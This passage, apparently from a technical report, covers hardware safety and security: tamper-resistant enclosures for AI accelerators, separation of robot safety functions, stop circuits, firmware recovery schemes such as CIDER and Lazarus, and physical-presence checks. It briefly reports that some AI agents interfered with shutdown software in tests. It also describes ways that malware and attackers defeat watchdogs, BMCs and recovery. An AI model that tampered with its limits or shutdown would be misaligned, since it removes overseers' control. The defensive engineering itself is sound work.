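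Erasing keys is less destructive, but it stops the accelerator only if the accelerator needs those keys to run. A manufacturer could encrypt the firmware with a key that the device erases when someone opens the enclosure. But as with a shared key, a leak by a single employee of the manufacturer could compromise every accelerator of that model, because an attacker could revive them all with one unencrypted copy of the firmware.

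Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. The companion report acknowledges that early versions may have to compromise on security. Resistance to attacks by states is therefore a design goal that no test yet supports. A treaty might need only a weaker property, that enclosures are hard to open in large numbers. A state that can open one enclosure in a laboratory gains little if it needs 10,000 accelerators and inspectors would notice the missing ones. Whether an enclosure has this property depends on the cost of opening each additional one, which nobody knows.

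### False alarms and sealed lids

Tamper response can also go off when nobody is attacking. A forklift may jolt a crate, or a cooling failure may push the temperature outside the permitted range. If 0.5% of a company's 10,000 accelerators have a false alarm each year, it loses 50 of them, which costs $1.5 million a year at $30,000 each. An attacker who only wants to do damage can destroy a device just by making a hole in its case.

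A device that only erases its keys survives, but it can no longer attest and may have to go back to the maker for new keys. A flat battery in the detection circuit could also send the camera post or the pump controller back to the maker. A robot should apply its brakes before it erases anything that its motion controller needs.

Legitimate repairs can look like attacks. Some of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs can be repaired without being sent back, by blowing fuses to permanently turn off a faulty memory channel. The repair also changed the measurements that the GPU reported, so attestation failed with older drivers, which did not recognise the new values. NVIDIA explained in an advisory that these failures did not indicate a security breach, and told customers to update their drivers. Until they updated, security teams could not tell from the error message whether a GPU had been repaired or tampered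 with.

Sealed enclosures also make ordinary failures more expensive. Suppose each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. In an enclosure with *n* accelerators, the chance that at least one fails that year is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 34% for eight accelerators and over 97% for a rack of 72. If nobody may open the enclosure, the owner must either go without the failed accelerators or replace the whole unit. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spares, which is easier in racks where a central switch connects the accelerators than in grids where each one passes data to its neighbours. Smaller enclosures waste less hardware, but they have to fit each accelerator closely and take longer to design.

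A designer can make the response less drastic by having the device stop work and report at the first abnormal reading, and destroy keys only when the mesh breaks, so the owner loses fewer devices to false alarms. But a patient attacker can then learn which readings the device tolerates and stay within that range.

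## Separating the safety function from the system it limits

A sealed enclosure does not protect a safety function from software already running inside it. If the program that plans a robot's movements can also edit the file that holds the speed limit, it can change the limit no matter how strong the case is. In tests, some AI agents have interfered with software meant to switch them off, so a designer should not assume that a program will not tamper with its limits.

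Separation means that the software being limited cannot change, delay or starve the function that limits it. Software can change a safety function by overwriting its code or settings, delay it by keeping the processor busy while a stop command waits, or starve it by withholding something it needs, such as memory, power or sensor readings. Protecting against one of these does not protect against the others. For example, software cannot change a stop routine stored in ROM, but the routine is useless if the main program keeps it from running.

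### One processor, two processors or a circuit

The cheapest form of separation is logical isolation, in which the safety program and the main program share a processor. A small supervising program uses hardware support to give each one its own memory and share of processor time. Both still depend on the same clock, power supply and supervisor, so a bug in the supervisor can expose the safety function. The main program may also slow the safety program by flooding the memory with requests, even if it cannot write to the safety program's memory.

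A separate safety processor has its own memory, clock and firmware, and it keeps working when the main computer hangs. But the two usually have to exchange data, so the protection depends on which commands the safety processor accepts. If it accepts a command to raise the speed limit, the main computer can raise the limit without breaking in. An attacker may also reprogram the safety processor itself, as attackers did with the Triton malware at a petrochemical plant.

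A hardwired circuit, such as a relay or a circuit breaker, contains no software, so only a person with tools can change it. But it can enforce only simple rules. A breaker can cut the supply to a rack of accelerators when the current passes a fixed value, but it can't hold each GPU to 800 watts. A hardwired circuit also can't replace a vision system that detects people. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives such a system as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety. A designer can combine the two by letting the vision system lower a robot's speed while a simpler device enforces a maximum that the vision system can't raise.

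Machine builders were separating safety functions from other controls long before they used AI. Standards treat separation as a well-tried principle for both hardware and software, according to the German occupational safety institute IFA (2017). For the most thorough separation, engineers write the safety program with separate tools and run it on a separate controller. Many companies prefer to use one set of tools for both programs because it costs less. In that case, the ordinary program must be unable to overwrite safety-related variables, and safety signals must always take priority.

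IFA's example of a forbidden link is a logical OR. Suppose *s* is true when the safety function permits movement, and *m* is true when the planning software commands it. If the motors run when *s* OR *m* is true, the planning software can keep them running after someone has pressed the stop button. If the motors run only when *s* AND *m* is true, either the safety function or the planning software can stop the robot, but moving it requires both.

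### The robot's stop button

In the weaker of two possible designs, the stop button sends a signal to the robot's main computer. The program that plans motion checks for the signal many times a second and, when it arrives, commands the motors to slow down. This works only while the program is running correctly. If the program hangs for 1.5 seconds while the robot is moving at two metres per second, the robot travels three metres before it starts to brake. An update, or an AI agent with permission to edit the program, could also remove the check.

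In the stronger design, the button is part of a circuit that runs to the motor drives, the electronics that feed the motors:

1. While the robot works, a current flows through closed contacts in the button and gives the drives permission to produce torque, the turning force in the motors.
2. Pressing the button opens the contacts and interrupts the current.
3. The drives can no longer produce torque, whatever the main computer commands. Engineers call this safe torque off.
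4. Springs apply the brakes, which the same current had been holding open.
5. The main computer receives a signal that the robot has stopped, but the stop does not depend on it.

A cut wire also interrupts the current, so the robot stops. Attestation would miss that fault, but this circuit responds to it at once.

Sudden braking can topple a robot or throw its load, so some designs give the main computer a short time to slow the robot smoothly. A separate timer then removes the torque, whether or not the robot has stopped. Suppose the timer allows half a second, and a robot moving at two metres per second slows at four metres per second squared, whether the computer or the spring-applied brakes are stopping it. If the computer brakes as commanded, the robot stops in half a metre. If the computer holds the robot's speed instead, the robot travels one metre before the timer acts and another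 half metre while the spring-applied brakes stop it. The software can delay the stop only by a known amount, so the owner can keep people at least 1.5 metres away.

The main threat to this circuit is a person who bypasses the button because they find the stops annoying. A short wire across the contacts keeps the current flowing when someone presses the button. Many buttons therefore have two sets of contacts in two circuits, and a monitor checks that both open together. The monitor detects a wire across one set at the next press, but wires across both sets can defeat the check.

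Designers can also remove the reason to defeat a safety function. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, the main international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, requires them to minimise any motivation to do so, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023). If restarting takes staff ten minutes after every stop, for example, a faster restart may protect the stop button better than a stronger case. The standard also requires a manual reset to respond to a change in the signal, so nobody can keep a machine reset by taping down the reset button.

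### Redundancy and performance levels

Parts of a stop circuit wear out even if nobody tampers with them. ISO 13849-1 grades each safety function from performance level (PL) a, the lowest, to PL e. Designers choose the level a function needs based on how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. Each level corresponds to a range of average rates of dangerous failures, which are those that could stop the function from working. The table gives the ranges from IFA and applies them to a fleet of 500 robots that each run for 4,000 hours a year.

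| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Expected failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 20 to 200 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 6 to 20 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 to 6 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 to 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 to 0.2 |

A dangerous failure is not yet an accident, because somebody has to need the stop before a test or a technician finds the fault.

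A single channel, meaning one path from button to motor, can reach PL c at best without self-tests, however reliable its parts are. To reach a higher level, the designer needs tests that find faults, a second channel that can stop the robot by itself, or both. If each of two channels has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that year is 1 in 1,000,000.

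The two channels are rarely quite independent. If 2% of failures have a cause that disables both, such as overheating, the chance of losing both this way is 1 in 50,000, which is 20 times higher than if they failed independently. IFA gives the example of a single power supply surge that makes two ordinary controllers fail. The standard therefore awards points for measures against common causes, and a two-channel design needs at least 65 out of 100.

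Redundancy also loses its value if one channel fails unnoticed. In the strictest designs, the controls must detect a single fault by the next time the function is needed, or keep working despite further faults. A design with one working channel and automatic tests must run the tests at least 100 times as often as people need the function, or about every 14 minutes for a stop that staff use once a day. Alternatively, the test can run at the moment of need if it still prevents the hazard.

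None of these figures accounts for deliberate attacks. iTeh Standards' *ISO/DTR 13849-3*, a summary of a draft report on calculating failure rates, notes that the models assume constant rates. Worn relays in a large fleet fail at a fairly steady rate, but an attacker may do nothing for years and then disable every robot on the same night. At PL e, the fleet should average at most one dangerous failure every five years, but a single hostile update with a valid signature could cause 500 dangerous failures.

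Two redundant channels are very reliable when they fail independently, because the chance that both fail is the product of their separate failure probabilities. That calculation doesn't hold against an attacker if both channels run the same firmware, since a flaw found in one is also in the other. Using different processors and different software, signed with separate keys, would force the attacker to break each channel separately. IFA recommends such diversity to protect against design errors, which also affect identical channels together. The maker must then write and maintain two programs.

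DGUV confirms that the 2023 edition doesn't cover IT security, although the standard acknowledges that attacks can affect safety functions and refers readers to other documents. The standard's chapter on software also has no specific requirements for software that uses AI. A buyer who sees "PL e" on a robot's stop function still needs separate evidence about tampering, because the rating is evidence only about faults.

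### When stopping is not safe

A separate and reliable stop function still has to put the machine in a safe state. The 2023 edition requires the designer to specify the reaction that leads to that state, how long it may take, and what the machine does if its energy supply fails.

An accelerator is usually easy to stop safely, because cutting its power only loses the owner's unsaved work. If 1,000 GPUs save their progress once an hour, a sudden shutdown loses 500 GPU-hours of work on average. Stopping safely is harder if the accelerator runs a model that guides a robot over the network, because switching off the server cuts off the robot's instructions. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that a lost connection not lead to a hazardous situation, so the robot needs a safe state that it can reach on its own.

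Cutting power to a robot that is holding a load can cause an accident. The Regulation forbids a machine to drop or eject what it is holding, even if its power fails. A gripper can meet this rule if springs close it and power opens it. An arm that would sink under its own weight needs mechanical brakes, and a hydraulic cylinder needs a valve that stops fluid from flowing back. IFA explains that the standard lets a designer treat a stop with power and a stop without power as two functions with different performance levels, since power is normally available.

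An arm that is held firmly is still dangerous if it has pinned someone against a wall. The Regulation allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements where necessary, and the arm could back away a few centimetres before its brakes engage. Rescuers also need a way to release the brakes by hand when there is no power.

A drone cannot safely shut down in the air. If its motors lose power at a height of 50 metres, it hits the ground at about 31 metres per second (over 110 kilometres an hour), ignoring air resistance. It is safer to hover, fly to a clear place and land, but that requires a charged battery, working sensors and trustworthy flight software. The designer can put an AI program that chooses the route on one computer and the landing routine on another, so that the drone can still land if the AI program crashes or the landing computer rejects its commands. If the flight computer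 fails too, a parachute may be the last option. An authenticated watchdog, which resets a device unless signed messages keep arriving, must not restart the flight computer in mid-air.

A ventilator's safe state is usually to keep breathing for the patient at a basic setting and sound an alarm. A drug pump's safe state depends on the drug. Stopping a sedative may be safe for some time, while stopping a drug that maintains blood pressure could kill the patient within minutes. A failed licence check or an opened case should therefore not switch off either machine. Instead, the maker can design the device so that, once staff have disconnected the current patient, it will not start for the next one.

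The safe state determines how much the designer has to protect. If cutting power is safe, the designer may only need to protect a relay and a few wires. The drone depends on thousands of lines of software to land safely, and an attacker who corrupts any critical part of that software can stop it from doing so.

### The BMC as rescuer and target

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a separate processor, so it can enforce a server's power limit even if an attacker controls the operating system. But the remote access that lets administrators recover a server through its BMC also lets an intruder damage the server.

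In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC software that AMI supplies to many server makers. NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes it as a way to bypass the BMC's login remotely. The flaw is in the code that handles the Redfish Host Interface, a channel that lets programs on the server communicate with the BMC. GIGABYTE's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) rates its severity 10.0, the highest possible score.

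According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, the flaw gives an intruder full administrative access without a password, allowing actions such as changing the firmware, restarting the server endlessly and setting voltages high enough to destroy hardware. Eclypsium also warns that AI data centres rely on BMCs to monitor the temperature and power use of their GPUs. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in making them sound serious, but other sources confirm the flaw and its severity.

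CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June, citing evidence of active exploitation. Eclypsium reports that it was the first BMC flaw on the list. US federal agencies had until 16 July to apply the vendor's fixes or, if none were available, stop using the product. The listing is good evidence that attackers had used the flaw, but it does not show that they used it to destroy hardware or remove a power limit.

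AMI had released its fix on 11 March, 106 days before the listing, but owners then had to wait for their server's maker to adapt it. HPE and Lenovo issued updates quickly, according to the security company Greenbone. GIGABYTE published its notice on 25 April, with different firmware versions for four groups of products. A data-centre company with servers from several makers would have had to follow several schedules.

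The BMC's independence from the operating system therefore gives little protection if an attacker can log in to it over the network. Owners can put BMCs on a separate network, as Eclypsium recommends, and close the channel from the server if they don't use it. An upper limit on voltage or current belongs in a component that the BMC cannot reprogram, such as the voltage regulator or the rack's circuit breaker. The BMC can then set lower limits in daily operation, but an intruder who takes over the BMC cannot exceed the fixed maximum.

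### European law on corrupted safety software

The Machinery Regulation makes some of this protection compulsory for robots, though not for servers. Connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data critical to meeting the safety requirements and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The same applies to hardware that carries signals giving access to critical software. If a machine can change its own behaviour and act with some autonomy, its control system must also keep it within its defined task and movement space.

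The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not. Records of changes to safety software have to remain available for five years, in case a national authority asks for proof of compliance. The log also needs to be separate from the planning software, because records that the planning software could edit would be poor evidence.

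Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". An owner who disables the stop on his own robot is not really a third party, but the rule against intentional corruption applies regardless of who does it. How much protection that rule requires depends largely on the word "adequately", which the Regulation does not define.

The manufacturer would normally rely on a harmonised standard, a European standard that gives those who follow it a legal presumption that they meet the corresponding requirements. Intertek (2026), a testing company, reported on 26 August that most machinery standards do not cover protection against corruption, and that a standard meant to do so, EN 50742, was still in development. DIN's *Safety of Machinery* describes that standard's scope as hardware, software and data that could influence a machine's safety. The 2025 edition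 of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, also added cybersecurity requirements, but only where cybersecurity affects the robot's safety.

The Regulation's date of application is still 20 January 2027, less than five months after Intertek's report. Some guides give 14 January, the date in the original text, but IBF Solutions lists the correction. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the European Commission to delay the cybersecurity provisions until December 2027, to align them with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and give companies time to find experts. A Northern Ireland Assembly document written after the EU amended the Regulation in July 2026 still gives 20 January, so the EU does not appear to have agreed.

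That amendment moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP reports that the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them to the Regulation. Until then, a robot maker that uses AI in a safety function must still meet the Regulation's general requirements, including protection against corruption, and may have to justify that protection without a harmonised standard.

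## Recovery without a person on site

Separate processors and signed updates can still fail, and then someone has to restore working firmware. In a warehouse, a technician can take a laptop to the robot. But if a company has 5,000 camera posts along motorways, all running the same firmware, an attacker who finds one flaw could disable them all overnight. A technician who could repair four a day would need 1,250 working days to fix them.

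Recovery has to restore corrupted firmware and critical settings. A reboot doesn't do this, because it runs whatever is in flash, including any malware. An ordinary update usually relies on the running firmware to download and install the new version, so malware that controls the firmware can block the update. Backups of user data don't repair the code that starts the device.

### A good copy and a way to install it

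Recovery needs a good copy of the firmware and a component that can install it when nothing else works. This component, the root of trust for recovery, checks the copy's signature and writes it to flash. Designers usually put the component in ROM, or in flash that a latch write-protects before ordinary firmware starts, because an attacker who could alter it could make every recovery install malware.

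A golden image is a good copy of the firmware, kept in storage that the running firmware cannot change. A device can recover from it without a network, but after five years the image may have many known flaws. To replace it safely, the start-up code has to check the new image and write it before the latch closes.

Many devices use paired slots instead, which are two places in flash that can each hold a full copy of the firmware:

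1. The device runs from slot A and writes an update to slot B.
2. It restarts from slot B on trial.
3. If the new firmware passes its tests, for instance by reaching the update server, the device marks slot B as good.
4. If the firmware crashes or never passes, the start-up code goes back to slot A.

Paired slots would have let the remote device that lost power halfway through an update recover. But they mainly protect against accidents, since malware that can write to both slots can corrupt both. A designer can add a small golden image that only connects to the network and downloads the rest. With 500 MB of firmware, two slots take 1 GB, and a 20 MB golden image adds 2% to that.

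NIST's guidelines leave the designer to choose where the good copy comes from and who starts the recovery.

| | Starts automatically | Waits for an administrator |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy on the device** | Works offline and within minutes, but may restore an old version with known flaws | Leaves time to save evidence, but someone has to be able to reach the device |
| **Copy from the network** | Can install the latest version, but needs a connection and exposes networking code to attack | Lets someone choose the version, but a large fleet may wait for days |

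### Repeated attacks and lost evidence

Automatic recovery can restore the version the attacker has just defeated, which starts the loop of break-in and recovery Regenscheid warns about. Suppose a pump controller takes 20 minutes to detect corrupted firmware and 10 minutes to restore it, and the attacker's program breaks in again after two minutes. The controller runs good firmware for two minutes in every 32, or about 6% of the time. Cutting the restoration to one minute raises this only to 9%. If the flash can survive 10,000 rewrites, the 32-minute loop wears it out in a little over seven months.

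The controller can escape the loop by installing a version without the flaw. Until such a version exists, the controller can start with its network connection off if the pump can work offline.

Recovery also destroys evidence. A reset clears the working memory, which may hold the only copy of the intruder's program, and the new image overwrites any altered code in flash. A hasty recovery could leave investigators with as little evidence as the damaged Polish controller did. A device with paired slots can install the good image in one and keep the corrupted image in the other, but it then has no fallback until someone has copied the evidence. Copying 500 MB at 2 Mbit/s takes about 33 minutes.

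A robot with corrupted firmware can brake and wait while someone copies its memory as evidence. A drone in flight or a pump that has to keep running can't wait, so its owner may have to give up that evidence.

### Dominance and gated boot

Xu and colleagues deal with a harder case, in which malware controls every device in a fleet and resists removal. They want the hub, the owner's server that manages the devices, to have what they call dominance, the ability to force a device within a bounded time to run any code the hub chooses. Their example is a traffic-light system with a limit of one hour. The chosen code could be repaired firmware or a temporary program that flashes the red lights.

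Their system, CIDER, combines a reset trigger, which forces the device to restart, with gated boot, which controls what runs afterwards. Unlike secure boot and measured boot, gated boot replaces unacceptable firmware with a version from the hub:

1. After a reset, trusted code derives the device's keys from its secret, as in DICE, and closes a latch that hides the secret.
2. If the previous run left an update in storage, the code checks the hub's signature, installs the update and resets the device.
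3. Otherwise, it closes a second latch to block changes to itself and looks for a boot ticket, the hub's signed permission to start the current firmware once.
4. If the ticket is valid, the code starts the reset trigger and then the firmware.
5. If there is no valid ticket, it starts a recovery module, which asks the hub for a ticket or an update, saves the reply and resets the device.

Each boot ticket contains a random number from the device's latest start, so malware can't reuse an old ticket. Normally, the firmware fetches the next ticket while it is running, so the device doesn't have to contact the hub at start-up.

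The recovery module contains networking code, which attackers can reach. CIDER therefore trusts it no more than ordinary firmware and closes all the latches before starting it. An attacker who takes over the module can save a false update, but the trusted code will reject it after the next reset because the hub did not sign it.

### Watchdogs that malware can use

Malware can avoid gated boot by never restarting the device. An ordinary watchdog timer doesn't prevent this, because malware can send the regular signal that keeps the timer from forcing a restart. MITRE's *Watchdog Timer (WDT)* warns that attackers who can reach the timer's controls can also change the time limit or switch off the restart.

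A recent piece of malware goes further and uses the watchdog to protect itself. Nozomi Networks' *Tengu* analyses this malware, a descendant of Mirai, which built large networks of hijacked cameras and routers. The samples that the company caught in its honeypots (decoy devices) got in by guessing passwords. Nozomi's detection rule is dated 7 July 2026.

The Tengu malware takes control of the hardware watchdog, if the device has one, and sends it the signals that keep it from rebooting the device. If an administrator kills the malware, the signals stop and the device reboots after about 30 seconds. Start-up entries that Tengu added earlier can then relaunch it. The malware also damages the programs that administrators use to restart or shut down the device.

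Nozomi Networks, which sells products that detect such infections, does not report how many devices were affected. One of Tengu's methods for surviving a restart appears unfinished. The company's account is good evidence that malware writers have built this function, but not that it has often defeated a repair.

The authenticated watchdog timer in CIDER accepts only messages from the hub. Trusted start-up code gives it a time limit and the hub's public key, and nothing can stop it or change these settings until the next reset. To postpone the reset, the firmware gets a random number from the watchdog and sends it to the hub with evidence of which firmware is running. The hub can reply with a deferral ticket that contains the same number and the amount of extra time. The hub signs each ticket, so malware cannot forge one, although it can pass one on.

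CIDER would prevent Tengu from taking over the watchdog, but it might not remove the malware. Gated boot hashes only the first program in the firmware, unless other software extends the check to more of the storage. Tengu's start-up entries could be outside the hashed part, in which case the device would pass the check and launch the malware again. The hub could still remove it by installing an image that overwrites those files.

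### Three prototypes

Xu and colleagues built CIDER on three circuit boards, ranging from a fairly powerful Linux computer to a small microcontroller. They used a separate board as the watchdog, with a chip that costs less than $3 when bought in bulk, and estimated that other parts could bring the cost below $1.

| | HummingBoard Edge | Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3 | Nucleo-L476RG |
|---|---|---|---|
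| Approximate price | $240 | $35, plus $120 for its connection board | $15 |
| Start-up without CIDER | 0.98 s | 1.25 s | 0.01 s |
| With a valid boot ticket | 1.25 s | 1.73 s | 4.35 s |
| Without a boot ticket | 6.42 s | 8.61 s | 17.50 s |
| With a 4 kB update | 15.60 s | 20.80 s | 30.20 s |
| Slowdown with a ticket every minute | 0.28% | 0.32% | 0.64% |

The slowdown is small even with a ticket every minute, which the researchers call unreasonably often. The start-up delay matters more on the cheapest board. If a motor controller that used to start in a hundredth of a second takes more than four seconds, the brakes have to hold the load alone until it starts.

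The existing hardware also needed changes. On the HummingBoard, software could reset the storage chip without resetting the processor, so running malware could have opened the latch. The researchers added a lock with a secret number to prevent this. On the Raspberry Pi module, the storage chip wasn't connected to the reset signal, so its latch stayed closed even after a restart until they soldered on a wire. A manufacturer who reads "write protection until reset" on a data sheet therefore has to check which reset ends the protection.

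CIDER has about 23,000 lines of code on the device, far more than many security systems that protect only secrets. Restoring a device requires drivers for its storage and network, and a bug in any of them could block recovery. Xu and colleagues don't claim that the code is free of bugs. But the trusted start-up code runs in a clean state before any untrusted program, and it checks every stored message with a cryptographic library that others have formally verified, or mathematically proved to meet its specification. The experiments measured speed and compatibility, so the evidence for security is mostly this analysis of the design.

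### Calculating the time limit

The longest time from the hub's decision to the new firmware is roughly

*T* = *L* + *B* + 8*S*/*R*

where *L* is the time left on the watchdog, *B* is the time for restarts, *S* is the size of the update in megabytes and *R* is the connection speed in megabits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits.

Suppose a camera post has just received a 60-minute ticket when the administrator discovers malware on it. The hub stops issuing tickets, so the post restarts when its current one expires. Restarting takes 30 seconds, and downloading 500 MB at 10 Mbit/s takes another 400 seconds. The total is 3,600 + 30 + 400 = 4,030 seconds, or about 67 minutes, not including the time needed to notice the malware or write a fix.

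A stored boot ticket can almost double the limit. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it lets old firmware survive one more reset, even if the hub has since identified that firmware as bad. If the watchdog again allows 60 minutes, the total rises to 7,660 seconds, or about 128 minutes. The researchers suggest a shorter timer to compensate. A 30-minute timer brings the total back down to about 68 minutes.

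Deferral tickets can cause a similar problem. As Xu and colleagues define them, each ticket adds to the time left, so undetected malware could collect several. The hub therefore has to keep track of how much time it has granted.

The recovery module also runs under the watchdog, which usually has a limit of seconds to minutes. For this camera post, the limit has to be longer than 400 seconds, or the reset will interrupt every download. A large AI model of 10 GB would take more than two hours to download at the same speed, so the designer could have the device restore its safety functions first and download the model later.

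### When the network fails

The watchdog also resets healthy devices that lose contact with the hub. Suppose the camera post renews its ticket every 20 minutes and each renewal sets the timer back to 60. If someone cuts the cable just before a renewal, the post has 40 minutes left. It then resets, even though its firmware is good. With a stored boot ticket it can run for another 60 minutes. Then it resets again, and the recovery module can't reach the hub.

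Longer tickets reduce these resets but give malware more time. A 24-hour ticket with hourly renewals would keep the post working during any outage of up to 23 hours, but the hub might need more than 24 hours to remove malware. The right length depends on whether the resets or the extra time for malware would do more harm. An air-quality sensor that only sends data is useless without a network, so its owner can choose a short ticket.

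For devices that also do useful work offline, Xu and colleagues suggest a safe mode, which is a second firmware image that is protected by a latch and runs with the network switched off. In their example, a lift keeps carrying passengers but can't send diagnostics. Safe mode should include the device's safety functions, since the device may stay in it for days.

The reset also has to be safe. Cooperating firmware can predict when the watchdog will act and prepare for it, for instance by stopping a robot's arm. Malware won't do this, so the arm's brakes have to engage automatically.

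### An honest hub and a reachable device

CIDER assumes that the hub is trustworthy and secure, which is a large assumption because whoever controls the hub's signing key can install any firmware on every device, including firmware without speed limits. An update can also replace the hub's public key, which is useful when the owner sells a device, but a thief could use it to lock the owner out. Joint signing with the vendor would make this harder, and a hardwired speed or power limit would still work if someone stole the key.

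Losing the hub can also cause harm. If the owner goes bankrupt and switches off the server, every device runs out of tickets. Some proposals for AI chips would use this effect deliberately to enforce expiring licences.

The second assumption is that nobody can block the network forever. Xu and colleagues cite figures for 2015 from the security company Symantec, which show that less than 1% of attacks that flood a network with traffic lasted more than 24 hours. Those figures are old, and they measure how long attackers chose to continue rather than how long they could have. Someone who controls the only router at a remote site may be able to interfere for weeks before anyone investigates.

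CIDER also leaves out physical attacks. Its external watchdog resets the main board through a wire, and anyone who can open the case can cut that wire. Dominance therefore helps an owner against remote attackers. It wouldn't help a regulator against the owner unless the regulator had a say in what the hub signed and the device had strong tamper protection.

### Lazarus for cheaper devices

*The Lazarus Effect* (2020) describes a successor to CIDER for cheap microcontrollers and identifies three gaps in earlier designs. A separate watchdog can be as complex as the small device it protects. Malware can make a device unrecoverable without touching the recovery code, for example by wearing out the flash or putting the processor into a sleep state in which the watchdog stops. Updating the recovery code changes the identity that DICE derives from it, so the hub no longer recognises the device.

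Lazarus puts the authenticated watchdog in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that ordinary software cannot access. This environment replaces hardware latches and controls access to the flash, the power settings and the ordinary watchdog that performs the reset. Software must request permission to write to flash, and Lazarus blocks excessive writes. When the recovery code is updated, the device uses an unchanging secret shared with the hub to prove that it is the same device as before.

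The prototype in *The Lazarus Effect* ran on one inexpensive chip and used about 14% of its 640 KB of flash. Start-up took about 1.4 seconds longer with a valid boot ticket, and installing a 58 KB update took just under 16 seconds in total. The slowdown was 0.8% with a ticket every minute and 0.01% with one every hour.

In exchange for these savings, the Lazarus watchdog depends on the main processor's isolation working correctly, whereas CIDER's external watchdog shares only a few wires with the main processor. The maker also has to list every part that malware could misuse. The prototype's Wi-Fi chip runs its own firmware, and the researchers treated the chip as safe even though others had compromised that type before. They closed its firmware update interface, but a flaw in the chip could still let an attacker cut the device off from the hub, which would prevent Lazarus from downloading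 a repair.

### Disputed guarantees

In *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus*, Al Atiiq and Gehrmann (2024) dispute the claim that both designs allow recovery whatever malware does to the firmware. They tested only Lazarus, whose code is public, but argue that CIDER has the same weaknesses because it works on similar principles.

Their first attack required control of a router between the device and the hub. *Principles and Solutions for Improved Availability and Code Vulnerability Detection* (Al Atiiq, 2025), a dissertation that includes the paper, reports that changing a single bit in the device's messages was enough to make the hub reject the requests. The device reset every hour for as long as the interference lasted, and the demonstration program stopped working between resets.

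This attack has much the same effect as cutting the cable, which the designers of both systems accept as a temporary problem. The hub can regain control once someone repairs the router. But malware on small routers is common, and the owner may not suspect the router when a camera post keeps restarting. Al Atiiq and Gehrmann also object that some devices, such as pacemakers, cannot tolerate such an attack for 48 hours, which *The Lazarus Effect* gives as the usual upper limit.

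The second attack used a known flaw in FreeRTOS, the small operating system in the Lazarus prototype. It prevented the device from starting its network connection, so the device could not get tickets and kept resetting. The evidence here is weaker, because the researchers first modified the software so that a program could trigger the flaw. Still, the attack illustrates that when a device stops communicating, neither the device nor the hub can easily distinguish a network fault from an attack on the software, which needs a different repair.

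Al Atiiq and Gehrmann propose two extra start-up modes for Lazarus. One tests whether the network or the software is causing the trouble, and the other runs a minimal program while the attack continues. They report that availability under a network attack rose from 1.66%, or about one minute in every hour, to 99.95%. The second figure counts time in the minimal program as available, so its value depends on what that program can do. It would be fair for a lift that still carries passengers, but misleading for a camera post that only keeps its clock running.

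### Several companies on one device

CIDER and Lazarus give one hub control over the whole device. A server at the edge of a network may run software for several companies, and none of them would want another to reset its programs. *Advanced System Resiliency Based on Virtualization Techniques for IoT Devices* (Röckl, Protsenko and colleagues, 2021) divides this control among several hubs. Each company runs its software in a virtual machine and has a hub that can reset that machine and replace its code. The company that owns the hardware has a hub that can recover the whole device.

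The hardware owner has strong dominance, which depends on no other hub. The other companies have weak dominance, which works only if the hardware owner's hub cooperates. A robot company that rents space on such a server could therefore recover its own software after an attack, unless the server's owner prevented it.

A virtual machine's ticket request includes observations of activity inside the machine, so the hub can refuse a ticket because of suspicious behaviour even if the firmware's hash is correct. This partly fills a gap in CIDER, which leaves attack detection to others.

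The drawback is that much more code has to work correctly. Röckl and colleagues report about 600,000 lines, roughly 26 times as many as in CIDER, not counting the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines. If an attacker takes over this trusted code, remote recovery no longer works, and the hardware owner has to send someone to the device.

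## Physical presence: reset buttons, key switches and service modes

When remote recovery fails and the owner sends a technician, the device must distinguish the technician from an attacker, but its password records may be corrupted and its network connection may be down. Many devices therefore accept a physical action, such as holding a button or turning a key, as permission to replace firmware or change protected settings.

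Regenscheid's draft for NIST allows someone at the machine to install unsigned firmware or a new public key. With the new key installed, the device would accept any firmware signed with the matching private key.

### What counts as presence

The draft's term is unambiguous physical presence, which means a local user whom malware cannot impersonate. Someone using a remote console does not qualify, because a BMC can pass on a remote administrator's keystrokes and the server's start-up firmware receives them as if they came from a local keyboard. An intruder who has taken over the BMC can therefore approve any on-screen prompt. Many BMCs can also imitate a press of the power button, so on those machines a button press does not prove that anyone is there.

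Suppose a robot has a service button wired to its main computer, where a program reads the button and sends the motor controller a message when someone presses it. Malware on the main computer can send the same message when nobody is near the robot. The motor controller receives only the message, so it cannot distinguish a real button press from a forged message.

Regenscheid therefore requires a trusted path, meaning that malware cannot manipulate any part of the route between the button and the component that acts on it. The most direct solution is to wire a button or a jumper (a small removable link between two pins) straight to that component, but this isn't practical for every chip in a crowded server. Alternatively, the device can accept the button press only early in start-up, before malware could be running, or a service processor such as the BMC can relay the signal over a protected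 channel. If the other components trust the BMC's signal, though, an attacker who controls the BMC can fake a button press at any time.

The technician also needs to know what they are approving. Regenscheid includes the graphics card among the parts that a trusted path may have to cover. If malware controls the screen, it can display "Install security update?" while it sends the firmware a request to remove the speed limit. The technician, who is physically present, then presses the button and approves the wrong change.

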